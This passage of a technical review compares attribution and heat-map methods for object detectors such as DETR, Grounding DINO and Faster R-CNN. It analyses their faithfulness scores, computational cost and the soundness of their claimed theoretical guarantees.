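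| Method | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, COCO | Insertion, RefCOCO | Deletion, RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.7477 | 0.0972 | 0.7922 | 0.3505 |
| Visual Precision Search | 0.7759 | 0.0479 | 0.8409 | 0.1159 |

Chen and colleagues report the gain in faithfulness on COCO as 50.7% in their abstract and 102.9% in their introduction. Both figures describe the same drop in the deletion score, from 0.0972 for D-RISE to 0.0479 for the new method. The first is relative to the D-RISE score and the second to the new score. Reductions are usually stated relative to the old score, which is also how they calculated the 66.9% they report for RefCOCO. On insertion, the gain on COCO was only 3.8%.

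### Does text make gradients unreliable?

ODAM did much worse than D-RISE on Grounding DINO, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model's fusion of text and image. This fusion lets an image feature affect a detection either directly or by changing the features of a word. They argue that the gradient ODAM uses therefore reflects both modalities, which makes it less effective at attributing the detection to the image alone.

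The comparison does not show that the text is the cause. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, tested ODAM on DETR, which takes no text. Its insertion score on COCO was 0.659, compared with 0.839 for D-RISE. On Faster R-CNN, the two methods were nearly level, at 0.854 and 0.867. Chen and colleagues' results for FCOS were also close, at 0.427 and 0.442. ODAM therefore fell well behind D-RISE on both transformers but stayed close on these two convolutional detectors. Attention between image positions is a more likely common cause, since it moves evidence away from where it was in the image. Text may add to the problem in Grounding DINO, but testing this would require blocking the exchange with the text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

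### The claimed guarantee

Chen and colleagues also claim that their search comes with a mathematical guarantee. It depends on diminishing returns, a property known as submodularity. Adding a region $b$ to a small set $A$ must gain at least as much as adding it to any larger set $B$ that contains $A$:

$$F(A\cup\{b\})-F(A)\;\geq\;F(B\cup\{b\})-F(B)$$

If this holds and adding a region never lowers $F$, choosing $k$ regions greedily gives at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest value of $F$ possible with $k$ regions.

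The property fails in a simple case. Suppose there are three regions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and any two of them are enough for a perfect detection, while one alone gives nothing. With no regions chosen, $F$ is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. With any single region chosen, it is still 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, because the other two are enough for the detection. With $a$ and $b$ chosen, it is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The returns therefore increase, since adding $b$ raises $F$ by 0 when no region has been chosen and by 2 when $a$ has.

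The theorem applies only if the added region is "contributing to model interpretation", which in the proof means that adding it improves both the box and the class score. This condition excludes $b$ as a first choice, because $b$ contributes nothing by itself. But Chen and colleagues introduced the collaboration score specifically for regions that matter only in combination with others, so the guarantee does not cover the cases the score was designed for.

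Requiring every region to contribute would not be enough either. Suppose that one region gives a clue score of 0.1, any two give 0.9 and all three give 1. Every addition helps, but adding $b$ gains 0.2 when it comes first and 1.6 after $a$. The proof excludes such cases by also assuming that the class score responds less to a new region when more regions are visible, which is nearly the conclusion to be proved.

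*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Because $F$ combines a set with its complement, a region adds exactly as much when it comes first as when it comes last. In the last example, $b$ adds 0.2 as the first region and 0.2 after both $a$ and $c$. Submodularity requires that a region's gain never increase as the set grows. Since the first and last gains are equal, $F$ can be submodular only if each region always adds the same amount, whatever else is visible. In that case, scoring each region once would give the ranking, and a search would be unnecessary.

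Judging by its scores, the search still appears to work well without the guarantee. How regions combine seems to depend on the detector. Gu and colleagues plotted the score during a greedy search on one image for two models. As more regions appeared, the gains mostly shrank for Grounding DINO but grew for Florence-2, so Florence-2's regions behaved more like the two-out-of-three example.

### The cost of ranking regions one at a time

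To rank 100 regions, the search tries 100 candidates for first place, 99 for second and so on, for a total of up to 5,050 candidate sets. The detector runs twice for each set, once with only that set visible and once with it removed, so the search takes up to 10,100 runs. Chen and colleagues' formula gives 5,050 because it counts each set once, but Gu and colleagues also report 10,100.

D-RISE can use the same 5,000 runs to explain every detection in an image, but Visual Precision Search has to start again for each detection because the regions it chooses depend on the target. For an image with seven objects, the average on COCO, Visual Precision Search would need about 70,000 runs. Using 50 regions cuts the number of runs to about a quarter but gives coarser maps and a somewhat lower insertion score.

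### VX-CODE and the joint effect of patches

A greedy search can also choose badly at the start. In the two-out-of-three example, no region has any effect alone, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the image has many irrelevant regions, the search could add several of them before finding a useful pair.

Yamauchi and colleagues' method, VX-CODE, can choose several patches at once. At each step it tries every group of $r$ remaining patches and keeps the group that contributes most to the detection, as measured by D-RISE's similarity without the objectness factor. With $r=2$, it would find a sufficient pair in the example at the first step.

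Yamauchi and colleagues describe the joint effect of two patches as an interaction. In its simplest form, where $f(S)$ is the score with only $S$ visible, it is the joint gain minus the individual gains:

$$I(i,j)=\big[f(\{i,j\})-f(\varnothing)\big]-\big[f(\{i\})-f(\varnothing)\big]-\big[f(\{j\})-f(\varnothing)\big]$$

For two of the three regions above, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so they are complementary. For the front and back of the car it is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.9, so they are redundant. VX-CODE picks the group with the best total score, which already includes these interactions, so it does not calculate them separately. It does not estimate the usual Shapley values, because it follows just one favourable order.

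One version of the method inserts patches into an empty image and the other deletes them from the full image, and the resulting maps can differ. For a surfboard that DETR detected, the insertion map included the sea around it, while the deletion map showed only the board. Both maps can be right, because the sea helps the detector recognise a surfboard when little else is visible, but removing the sea may barely affect the detection when the whole board is visible.

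In another test, Yamauchi and colleagues trained a detector on images, 70% of which had a square marker just outside the top right corner of an object's box. For an aeroplane, VX-CODE highlighted both the marker and the aeroplane, while D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ highlighted only the marker.

The table shows results for 1,000 confident detections on COCO.

| Method | Insertion, DETR | Deletion, DETR | Insertion, Faster R-CNN | Deletion, Faster R-CNN |
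|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.839 | 0.149 | 0.867 | 0.152 |
| ODAM | 0.659 | 0.150 | 0.854 | 0.148 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.871 | 0.114 | 0.900 | 0.126 |
| VX-CODE, one patch at a time | 0.904 | 0.053 | 0.912 | 0.072 |
| VX-CODE, three at a time | 0.909 | 0.052 | 0.922 | 0.067 |

VX-CODE achieves most of its improvement when it chooses one patch at a time. This version already accounts for some joint effects, because it judges each new patch together with those already chosen, and choosing patches in groups adds little on average. The comparison also favours VX-CODE, because it uses its insertion map for the insertion test and its deletion map for the deletion test, while the other methods use a single map for both. Even so, on PASCAL VOC with Faster R-CNN, it scored lower than SSGrad-CAM++ on insertion (0.850 against 0.890).

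The same advantage affects a comparison with Visual Precision Search on 100 of Grounding DINO's detections. VX-CODE scored 0.962 on insertion and 0.211 on deletion, against 0.946 and 0.300 for Visual Precision Search. VX-CODE chose one patch at a time in this test, so choosing patches in groups cannot explain its lead.

Choosing patches in groups takes a lot of computation, since 100 patches give 4,950 pairs to try in the first step alone. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore form pairs only from the 30 patches with the largest individual effects, and choose patches singly once they have picked a tenth of the total. For DETR, these two shortcuts reduced the time per detection from 768 seconds to 96, with almost the same scores. However, the first shortcut can miss patches that matter only in combination, because their individual effects are too small to place them among the 30.

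### PhaseWin

Gu and colleagues' PhaseWin saves runs differently. Visual Precision Search rescores every remaining region after each choice, although most are unlikely to be chosen next. PhaseWin instead scores all the remaining regions once at the start of each phase and selects the best. It then sorts the others by how their gains compare with that region's.

Suppose four regions have gains of 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.01, and the two thresholds are 50% and 5% of the best gain, or 0.20 and 0.02. PhaseWin adds the region with 0.40 to the ranking, treats the one with 0.35 as promising and considers it in the current phase, leaves the one with 0.10 for the next phase, and discards the one with 0.01. It rescores only a few promising regions at a time, and it ends the phase early if their new gains have fallen too far. A discarded region might have become useful later in combination with others,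 but Gu and colleagues set the lower threshold so low that PhaseWin rarely discards any.

The table shows results for Grounding DINO's correct detections on COCO. The full greedy search is Visual Precision Search.

| Method | Runs of the detector | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, 100 regions | 10,100 | 0.546 | 0.038 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.041 |
| Greedy search, 50 regions | 2,549 | 0.520 | 0.038 |
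| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 537 | 0.479 | 0.042 |
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.441 | 0.040 |

With 50 regions, PhaseWin needed about a ninth of D-RISE's runs and did better on insertion, though slightly worse on deletion. PhaseWin with 100 regions is harder to recommend, because the full search with 50 regions needed fewer runs and scored better on both measures. The same was true on LVIS. On RefCOCO, PhaseWin with 100 regions scored slightly better on insertion but worse on deletion.

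Gu and colleagues report that PhaseWin is 3.2 to 29 times faster than the full search on Grounding DINO. The 29-fold figure comes from comparing PhaseWin on 50 regions with the full search on 100, for objects that the detector had missed. When both used 100 regions, the speed-up for those objects was 6.7 times. PhaseWin saved far less on Florence-2. On COCO, it used 2,184 runs and had an insertion score of 0.762, while the full search used 2,548 runs and scored 0.768. If regions help mainly in combination, as they seem to in Florence-2, early scores are a poor guide to which regions can be left until later.

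Gu and colleagues also offer a proof that the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of regions, but its main assumption conflicts with the symmetry they point out. The proof assumes that regions fall into a limited number of blocks, such as the parts of an object, and that the first region from a block adds a lot while later ones add little. In a block of two regions, either one would then add a lot if ranked first overall and little if ranked last, but the symmetry requires these two gains to be equal. The assumption can therefore hold for $F$ only if every block is a single region. In that case the number of blocks grows with the number of regions, and the proof no longer shows that the number of runs grows proportionally. The savings in the table are real, but the evidence for them is experimental.

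### Starting the search from a better set

PhaseWin's remaining gap to the full search comes largely from a minority of images. In tests on image classifiers, early scores predicted later ones poorly for about 13% of images, and the gap was within 2% when those images were excluded. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, suspect that the division into regions is part of the cause, because it can split a useful piece of evidence into fragments that have little effect on their own.

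Even the full search can miss the best small set. Suppose region $a$ alone scores 0.5, and $b$ and $c$ score 0.3 each. Together $b$ and $c$ score 0.9, while $a$ with either of them scores 0.6. A greedy search for the highest score picks $a$ first, so it reaches only 0.6 after two steps.

The paper proposes two ways to find a better starting point for the search. CoPAIR merges neighbouring regions into larger groups and scores each group alone. It then tries all pairs of the best groups and usually keeps the best pair. Since a group may include irrelevant regions, CoPAIR ranks the regions inside the chosen groups and keeps only as many as are needed to reach 80% of the groups' score. A greedy search or PhaseWin then ranks all the remaining regions.

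TRACE searches directly for the best set of a fixed size, such as ten regions. It draws many random sets of that size, scores them, and makes the regions that appear most often in the best sets more likely to be drawn in the next round. After repeating this over several rounds, it returns the best set it has seen, which may not be the best possible. The number of detector runs depends on the number of rounds and the number of sets per round, not on how finely the image is divided.

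In one example, a vision-language model wrongly answered "yes" to a question. Starting the search for the evidence behind this answer from TRACE's set raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. On RePOPE, a benchmark for such errors, a single mask from TRACE corrected 94.4% of the cases for one model and 96.0% for another. The experiments cover image classifiers and vision-language models, not detectors. For these models the score is a single probability, and the main experiments check only whether a set is sufficient, which takes one model run per set. A detector would need a score that also depends on the predicted box, and checking what happens when the set is removed would double the number of runs.

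## Reading attention and object queries in detection transformers

For each detection, a detection transformer computes an attention weight for every position of the encoded feature map. These weights can be displayed as a heat map without running the detector thousands of times, as masking methods and region searches do to find out which parts of an image matter. However, an attention weight only measures how much of a position's features a layer mixes in. The position's effect on the detection also depends on what those features contain and how later layers use them.

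### How DETR computes attention

In an attention layer, every element that collects information has a query vector $Q_i$, and every element that supplies it has a key vector $K_j$ and a value vector $V_j$. The layer compares queries with keys to get the weights, then uses the weights to add up the values:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{Q_i\cdot K_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_k e^{Q_i\cdot K_k/\sqrt d}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}V_j$$

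Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The weights for each collecting element add up to 1. The layer adds the result to the element's previous vector, so information can also pass through a layer without going through attention.

DETR uses self-attention among image positions and among object queries, and cross-attention from the queries to the encoded image. Most attention heat maps show cross-attention, because it links one detection to image positions. DETR encodes an image of 800 × 1,024 pixels as 25 × 32 = 800 positions. Each layer runs eight attention heads, which are parallel copies of the calculation with separate learned parameters. Over six decoder layers, one detection has 38,400 cross-attention weights, so a heat map depends on the choice of layer and the method of combining heads.

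### Whole objects in the encoder, extremities in the decoder

Carion and colleagues picked a few points in a photograph and plotted the last encoder layer's attention from each one. The maps suggest that the encoder already separates individual objects. This could explain why the decoder attends mostly to heads and legs. Once the objects are separate, the decoder may need only their extremities to find the class and the boundaries.

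This is a hypothesis based on pictures. The closest test was training DETR without an encoder, which lowered its AP from 40.6 to 36.7 overall and by 6.0 points on large objects. The encoder helps, but a model that still reaches 36.7 AP without it must be able to tell most objects apart.

The encoder also makes the decoder's attention maps harder to interpret, because a high weight on a cat's ear can reflect information the encoder moved there from the sofa under the cat.

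### Queries tied to positions

In DETR's cross-attention, each query vector is the sum of a content part $c_q$, which holds what the query has collected so far, and the learned object query $p_q$. Each key is the sum of the image content $c_k$ and a code for its position $p_k$. Leaving aside the learned projections, the match between them has four terms:

$$(c_q+p_q)\cdot(c_k+p_k)=c_q\cdot c_k+c_q\cdot p_k+p_q\cdot c_k+p_q\cdot p_k$$

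A high weight therefore doesn't show whether the query matched a position's appearance or its location. In *Conditional DETR for Fast Training Convergence*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2021) kept only the first and last terms, so each head has one map for content and another for location. They compute $p_q$ from the query's content from the previous layer and a reference point in the image.

The location maps are easy to read. In the published examples, four heads each highlight a band along one side of the object's box, a fifth highlights a small region inside it, and the other three repeat some of these patterns. The content maps are more scattered. In one example, they highlighted similar parts of two cows, and the location maps narrowed these down to the right cow. The split between the sides of the box and its interior resembles Zhao and Chan's gradient maps, where the sides of a box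 depended on the object's extremities and the class score mostly on its centre.

The original DETR seems to learn something similar, but slowly. After 50 passes through the training data, its maps showed only two of the four sides in Meng and colleagues' example, but after 500 passes they showed all four. DETR also relies little on its learned object queries for location. When Meng and colleagues removed the object queries and position codes from the second decoder layer onwards, AP after 50 passes fell only from 34.9 to 34.0. Where a DETR query attends therefore depends mostly on its content vector, which is the harder part to interpret.

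Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DAB-DETR*, plotted how strongly four randomly chosen learned queries matched each position code. Two of the maps had more than one centre, and the others covered areas that were too large or too small to be useful. Their model replaces each learned vector with a box $(x,y,w,h)$. The centre determines where the query collects features, the width and height stretch its attention into an oval, and every decoder layer corrects all four numbers. A person can draw the query as a box on the image before the first layer and follow each correction.

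To find out why DETR trains slowly, Liu and colleagues gave an untrained DETR the learned queries from a trained one. This helped only slightly, and only early in training, whereas using box coordinates as queries made training faster and detection more accurate. The form of the queries therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than the difficulty of learning them.

Both designs were attempts to speed up training, and easier interpretation was a side effect. *Box-DETR* (2023) describes the location term as a soft mask that steers the content match towards regions of interest, and it criticises how DAB-DETR builds box size into this mask. The content vector, which has to carry whatever makes the model output "cat" instead of "dog", remains as hard to interpret as before. These designs therefore make it clearer where a query collects its evidence but reveal little about why it outputs a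 particular label.

### What a query specialises in

For 20 of DETR's 100 queries, Carion and colleagues plotted the centre of every box predicted on COCO's validation images. Each query favoured several combinations of image region and box size, and almost all could also predict a box covering most of the image, a common size in COCO. Knowing which query produced a detection therefore gives only a rough idea of the box's likely position and size.

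Queries do not seem to specialise strongly by class. No training image contains more than 13 giraffes, but DETR found all 24 giraffes in an artificial image that Carion and colleagues made. Each query yields one detection, so at least 24 queries can output "giraffe". This test covers only one image and one class, but the result would be very unlikely if the 100 queries were divided among the 80 classes.

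### How queries suppress duplicates

Carion and colleagues' test with NMS suggested that interactions between queries remove duplicate detections. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) provides more direct evidence by replacing the self-attention between queries with layers that process each query separately. It compares the effect on Deformable DETR, a variant in which each query samples a few points instead of attending to every position, and on DETA, a related detector that assigns several queries to each object and removes duplicates with NMS.

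| Attention in the decoder | Deformable DETR, AP | DETA, AP |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 43.2 | 46.5 |
| No self-attention between queries | 34.7 | 46.6 |
| No cross-attention to the image | 7.2 | 9.3 |

Deformable DETR lost 8.5 AP points without self-attention, while DETA lost none. This is strong evidence that self-attention between queries contributes to AP mainly by removing duplicates. But the results concern the design as a whole, so they do not show which query suppressed which in a given image. To find out, an experimenter could block the attention between two queries in a trained detector and check whether a second box appears.

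According to *DS-Det* (2025), self-attention removes duplicates by comparing the queries' features and lowering the class scores of redundant boxes. A suppressed duplicate therefore still has a class score, and a gradient method can help find what kept it low.

However, a high weight between two queries does not necessarily mean suppression. *EGTR* (2024) uses the same self-attention weights to extract relations between objects, such as a person riding a horse.

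Some newer designs make suppression more explicit. NMS relies on how boxes overlap, so *Relation DETR* (2024) adds the relative positions of the queries' boxes to their self-attention. *MDS-DETR* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a symmetry problem. An ordinary decoder gives identical queries identical outputs, but removing a duplicate means keeping one and suppressing the other. DETR's learned queries differ, which makes suppression possible, but the decoder may still have to amplify a very small difference.

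To solve this, they sort the queries by confidence before the last layer and let each one attend only to more confident queries. Suppose two queries have scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for the same cat and a third has 0.6 for a dog. The 0.8 query can attend to the 0.9 query, but not the other way round, so the comparison can identify only the 0.8 query as a duplicate. The dog query can attend to both cat queries, although neither is a duplicate of it. An additional learned vector, the "true positive token", gives queries without a higher-scoring duplicate something harmless to attend to.

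The last layer has no access to the image and doesn't change the boxes, so it can only adjust class scores. With 300 queries and 12 passes through the training data, the model scored 49.8 AP on COCO, compared with 47.0 for an improved Deformable DETR.

Lee and colleagues call this suppression explainable. This is true of its direction, because the mask prevents a less confident query from suppressing a more confident one in that layer. But finding out which of several more confident queries suppressed a given query would still require interpreting attention weights.

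### A large weight can have little effect

Suppose a query gives a weight of 0.2 to a cat's ear and 0.8 to the sofa. If the ear's value vector raises the "cat" score by 2 per unit of weight and the sofa's value vector raises it by 0.1, the ear contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the sofa 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The attention map would show the sofa as four times as important as the ear, although the sofa contributes only a fifth as much to the score. A value vector can also lower the score, in which case a region with a high weight is evidence against "cat".

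Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, therefore multiply each attention weight by its gradient, the amount by which the class score changes per unit of weight. Because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, this gradient measures the effect of the value vector. In the example, the gradients are 2 and 0.1. For an attention map $A$, they drop the negative products and average the rest over the heads:

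$$\bar A=\text{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big]$$

A table $R$ keeps track of how much each element owes to every other. For the encoder, $R^{ee}$ starts as the identity matrix, since each position initially contains only its own information. Each self-attention layer updates it:

$$R^{ee}\leftarrow R^{ee}+\bar A R^{ee}$$

The table for the decoder's queries, $R^{dd}$, works in the same way. $R^{de}$ links queries to image positions and starts at zero. Each cross-attention layer adds to it:

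$$R^{de}\leftarrow R^{de}+(\bar R^{dd})^\top\bar A\,\bar R^{ee}$$

The bars over $R$ mark a rescaling that gives equal weight to a position's own information and the information it received from attention. The rescaling subtracts the identity matrix, makes each row add up to 1, and adds the identity back. Each query's row of $R^{de}$ is the heat map for its detection.

Continuing the example, suppose the encoder has one layer with one head. The first row and column stand for the ear and the second for the sofa:

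$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.7&0.3\end{pmatrix},\quad \nabla A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the identity gives $R^{ee}$, and the rescaling turns it into:

$$\bar R^{ee}=\begin{pmatrix}1.75&0.25\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The cross-attention products are 0.4 and 0.08. With a single query that has not yet exchanged information with any other, the factor for the decoder is 1, so the heat map is:

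$$(0.4,\;0.08)\,\bar R^{ee}=(0.70,\;0.26)$$

The ear now ranks first. Of the sofa's 0.26, 0.10 came from information that the encoder had moved to the ear's position. A map of cross-attention alone would not show this contribution. In later decoder layers, self-attention also passes relevance between queries, so a detection's map can include part of another query's map.

Like ODAM, the rule drops evidence against the class and can fail where a score has levelled off. Cui and Fan include it among the methods that lack an explicit baseline.

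### How well the rule worked on DETR

Chefer and colleagues turned each heat map into an outline of the object and compared it with COCO's annotated outlines. Their rule scored 13.1 AP, while raw attention from the last layer scored 5.6 and Grad-CAM scored 2.3. Attention rollout, which combines attention across layers without gradients, scored 0.1. These scores are low even though the test was lenient. It accepted outlines with an IoU of only 0.2 and excluded small objects. With a stricter threshold, the other methods did only slightly better than chance.

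An outline test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Chefer and colleagues also removed inputs in order of importance, which is closer to a test of faithfulness, but only for image classifiers and models that answer questions about images, not for DETR.

### EIVE

Xiang and colleagues' EIVE (end-to-end instance-specific visual explanations), published in June 2026, returns to using attention without gradients. It applies a fixed formula to the cross-attention weights that the detector already computes. It has no network trained to produce heat maps, although its name might suggest one.

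To explain a given box and class, EIVE scores each query in the last decoder layer by multiplying its probability for the class by the IoU between its box and the given box. It picks the query with the highest score and collects that query's attention maps from all six layers. For detectors that sample a few points at several scales, it places each point's weight on a grid, enlarges the grids to the size of the image and averages them.

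EIVE combines the layers by computing a weighted arithmetic mean and a weighted geometric mean at each position, with more weight on layers where the query already matched the target well. The final map is the square root of their product, which favours positions that the query attends to in every layer. Suppose two layers have equal weight. A position with attention of 0.4 in both layers keeps a value of 0.4. A position with 0.5 in one layer and 0.02 in the other has an arithmetic mean of 0.26 and a geometric mean of 0.10, so its final value is 0.16.

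The table shows COCO results for DETR and for DINO, the DETR descendant that Grounding DINO extends. The insertion and deletion metrics here track the class score.

| Detector and method | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing game | Heat inside the box | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ODAM | 0.178 | 0.768 | 59.8% | 25.7% | 0.17 |
| DETR, D-RISE | 0.177 | 0.773 | 59.3% | 9.4% | 18.0 |
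| DETR, Visual Precision Search | 0.238 | 0.796 | 27.7% | 17.3% | 63.0 |
| DETR, EIVE | 0.229 | 0.730 | 84.8% | 77.4% | 0.04 |
| DINO, ODAM | 0.278 | 0.325 | 81.9% | 34.7% | 0.25 |
| DINO, D-RISE | 0.246 | 0.319 | 72.0% | 11.1% | 55.7 |
| DINO, Visual Precision Search | 0.281 | 0.317 | 35.0% | 25.1% | 118.3 |
| DINO, EIVE | 0.318 | 0.322 | 72.6% | 75.9% | 0.08 |

EIVE is by far the fastest method, and its heatmaps are much more concentrated on the object. Its lead in faithfulness is less consistent. Xiang and colleagues tested five detectors on COCO, and EIVE had the best insertion score for three of them and the best deletion score only for DETR. When insertion measured the box's IoU instead of the class score, EIVE came first for all five.

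The settings put the slower methods at a disadvantage. D-RISE used 2,000 masks instead of its usual 5,000, and Visual Precision Search used 50 regions instead of 100. Visual Precision Search's pointing-game score of 35.0% on DINO is hard to reconcile with the 98.9% that Chen and colleagues reported on Grounding DINO, a closely related detector. The comparison leaves out Chefer and colleagues' rule, the most obvious competitor for these detectors. It covers only correct detections, with the annotated box and class as the target.

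Most of EIVE's performance on DETR comes from the last decoder layer. With only that layer, the two means are identical and the map is the query's attention. This map scored 0.224 on insertion and 82.2% in the pointing game, nearly as high as with all six layers. Raw attention had done badly in Chefer and colleagues' test, but that test measures something different. A map that highlights only a cat's ears and paws can pass the pointing game but outline the cat poorly.

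The formula for combining layers matters more for how concentrated the map is than for the pointing-game score, which barely changed on Deformable DETR. There, the formula raised the share of heat inside the box to 91.6%, from 74.5% with a plain average. Xiang and colleagues did not report insertion or deletion scores for this comparison, so the sharper maps may not be more faithful.

### Does EIVE show the detector's reasons?

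EIVE displays attention weights that the detector used, whereas FSOD's trained network only predicts a map. EIVE's weights can still be misleading because of the value vectors and the mixing in the encoder. The geometric mean also understates evidence that reached the query in only one layer, even if that evidence was decisive.

EIVE's maps also omit self-attention between queries, so they would not explain why one query gets a high score while another is suppressed as a duplicate and gets a low one. Both queries can attend to the same parts of a cat and have nearly identical maps.

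Xiang and colleagues also offer an optional training loss that does shape the maps. If $M_{\text{rel}}$ is the attention in or near an object's annotated box and $M_{\text{far}}$ the attention far from it, the loss is:

$$-\log\frac{M_{\text{rel}}}{M_{\text{rel}}+M_{\text{far}}}$$

For example, values of 0.6 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.29. The loss falls as attention moves towards the box. For Deformable DETR with 800-pixel images, adding this loss raised the share of heat inside the box from 79.5% to 93.8%, the insertion score from 0.327 to 0.357, and mAP from 38.2 to 39.6.

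The loss changes the detector itself, not just how its attention maps look. But it only controls where the decoder collects features, and the encoder may already have mixed background information into the features inside the box. An experimenter could test whether the detector relies less on context by erasing the backgrounds of test images and comparing how far scores fall for detectors trained with and without the extra loss.

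## Training detectors to be easier to explain

EIVE's optional loss changes the detector during training so that its attention falls closer to the object. Other researchers have added losses on gradient heat maps, or changed the network so that every detection comes with a division into parts, a prototype or a set of named concepts. These changes can reduce accuracy, and the detector may still not work the way its explanation suggests.

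### A parse tree for each box

The second stage of Faster R-CNN typically divides a proposal into 7 × 7 cells, flattens their features into one list and feeds it to two fully connected layers. Nothing in that list corresponds to a part of an object. In *Towards Interpretable Object Detection by Unfolding Latent Structures*, Wu and Song (2019) instead have the network divide each proposal into rectangular parts, and the division can differ from one detection to the next. They train it on ordinary boxes and class labels, without part labels.

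The possible divisions form an AND-OR graph. A rectangle of cells can stay whole as one part, or a horizontal or vertical cut can split it into two smaller rectangles, which can be divided in the same way. A grid of 5 × 5 cells contains 225 rectangles, and a small sub-network gives each of them a value between 0 and 1. The value of a cut is the average of the values of the two rectangles it creates, and a rectangle takes the value of its best option. The network calculates these values from single cells up to the whole proposal, then works back down, picking the best option at each step to form the parse tree.

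For example, suppose a proposal around a cat has 2 × 2 cells. The whole proposal has a value of 0.5, the top row 0.9, the bottom row 0.3, the left column 0.4 and the right column 0.6. The single cells have values of 0.5 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.8 and 0.6 in the bottom row. Splitting the bottom row raises its value from 0.3 to an average of 0.7, but splitting the top row would lower its value from 0.9 to 0.4. A horizontal cut through the proposal therefore gives (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. The best vertical cut gives 0.63, so the tree has one wide part above two small ones.

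The network sets the features of all the other rectangles to zero before it computes the class and the box, so the tree affects the detection. But a further layer then mixes the parts' features, so the tree doesn't show how much each part contributed to "cat". An earlier version, described in *Towards Interpretable R-CNN by Unfolding Latent Structures* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2017), gave each part its own score for every class and averaged the scores over the tree, so a person could see how much each part contributed to the class score. That tree explained only the label, because a separate branch computed the box.

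Wu and Song tried three ways of using the values. The table shows results with a 5 × 5 grid.

| Detector | mAP, PASCAL VOC 2007 | AP, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 82.1 | 38.5 |
| Parse tree, parts weighted by value | 82.1 | 38.2 |
| Parse tree, only the highest-valued parts kept | 80.4 | 37.0 |
| Parse tree, the highest-valued parts removed | 81.4 | 38.0 |

The first version lost almost no accuracy. Removing the highest-valued parts was meant to make the network explore other divisions, and most of the published example trees come from the version that does this. Removing those parts did less harm than keeping only them, which suggests that a high value is a weak sign that the detector needs a part, although the rectangles overlap so heavily that the remaining ones can probably make up for the ones removed.

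It is unknown whether the learned parts match parts that people have names for, such as heads or wheels. Wu and Song did not compare them with labelled parts, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did for single filters, and they concede that the "meaningfulness" of the learned graph is hard to interpret. There is reason to doubt a close match, because the parts are rectangles that together have to cover the whole proposal, so a cat's leg and the carpet beside it can easily end up in the same part. Wu and Song suggest that future training should require objects of one class to share a small number of divisions, and the division to stay the same when the image changes slightly. Even if a division met both requirements, its parts might not match any that have names.

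### A loss on the heat maps

Odam-Train, Zhao and Chan's scheme for reducing leakage between ODAM's maps of neighbouring objects, adds two losses to the detector's usual training. For each annotated object, they take the prediction whose box fits best and call its heat map $H_{\text{best}}$. The consistency loss compares it with the maps $H_n$ of other predictions for the same object, and the separation loss compares it with the maps $H_m$ of predictions for different objects:

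$$L_{\text{con}}=\sum-\log\cos(H_{\text{best}},H_n),\qquad L_{\text{sep}}=\sum-\log\big(1-\cos(H_{\text{best}},H_m)\big)$$

Suppose the image has two regions and the best map for a woman is (1, 0). A second prediction for her has the map (0.8, 0.6), so its cosine with the best map is 0.8 and the consistency loss is 0.22. The man beside her has the map (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.6 with her best map and a separation loss of 0.92. Training therefore pushes hardest to move the heat in the man's map off the woman's region.

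Once the heat maps differ between people, they can help remove duplicate boxes. Odam-NMS checks the correlation between two heat maps as well as the IoU of their boxes. If the IoU is at least 0.5, it still keeps the lower-scoring box if the correlation is 0.2 or less. If the IoU is lower, it deletes that box if the correlation is above 0.8. It could therefore keep both boxes when one person stands behind another and the IoU is 0.6, but it would delete a stray box around one person's upper body.

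The table gives results on CrowdHuman, with AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The miss rate is the share of people missed, averaged over several false-alarm rates, so lower is better. Without Odam-Train, Odam-NMS worked better with stricter correlation thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, which the third row uses.

| Training | Duplicate removal | AP, FCOS | Miss rate, FCOS | AP, Faster R-CNN | Miss rate, Faster R-CNN |
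|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | NMS | 87.8 | 45.5 | 86.9 | 43.2 |
| Odam-Train | NMS | 87.5 | 45.6 | 87.0 | 43.8 |
| Ordinary | Odam-NMS | 88.6 | 45.5 | 89.0 | 43.7 |
| Odam-Train | Odam-NMS | 89.3 | 44.5 | 88.1 | 42.8 |

For FCOS, the full method raised AP from 87.8 to 89.3 and cut the miss rate from 45.5 to 44.5. It found 75.1% of the people whose boxes overlap someone else's by more than 0.5, up from 61.6%. It also took longer to process each image, 0.178 seconds instead of 0.114.

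Odam-Train accounts for only part of the improvement. It made little difference with ordinary NMS, and about half of FCOS's gain in AP came from comparing the heat maps of a normally trained detector. Faster R-CNN had a higher AP without the special training, but a worse miss rate. Better duplicate removal also does not prove that the heat maps are faithful, because it only requires the maps for different people to differ. FeatureNMS, which learns a feature vector for each prediction to help remove duplicates, also reached 89.3 AP with FCOS, but it did much worse than ordinary NMS with Faster R-CNN.

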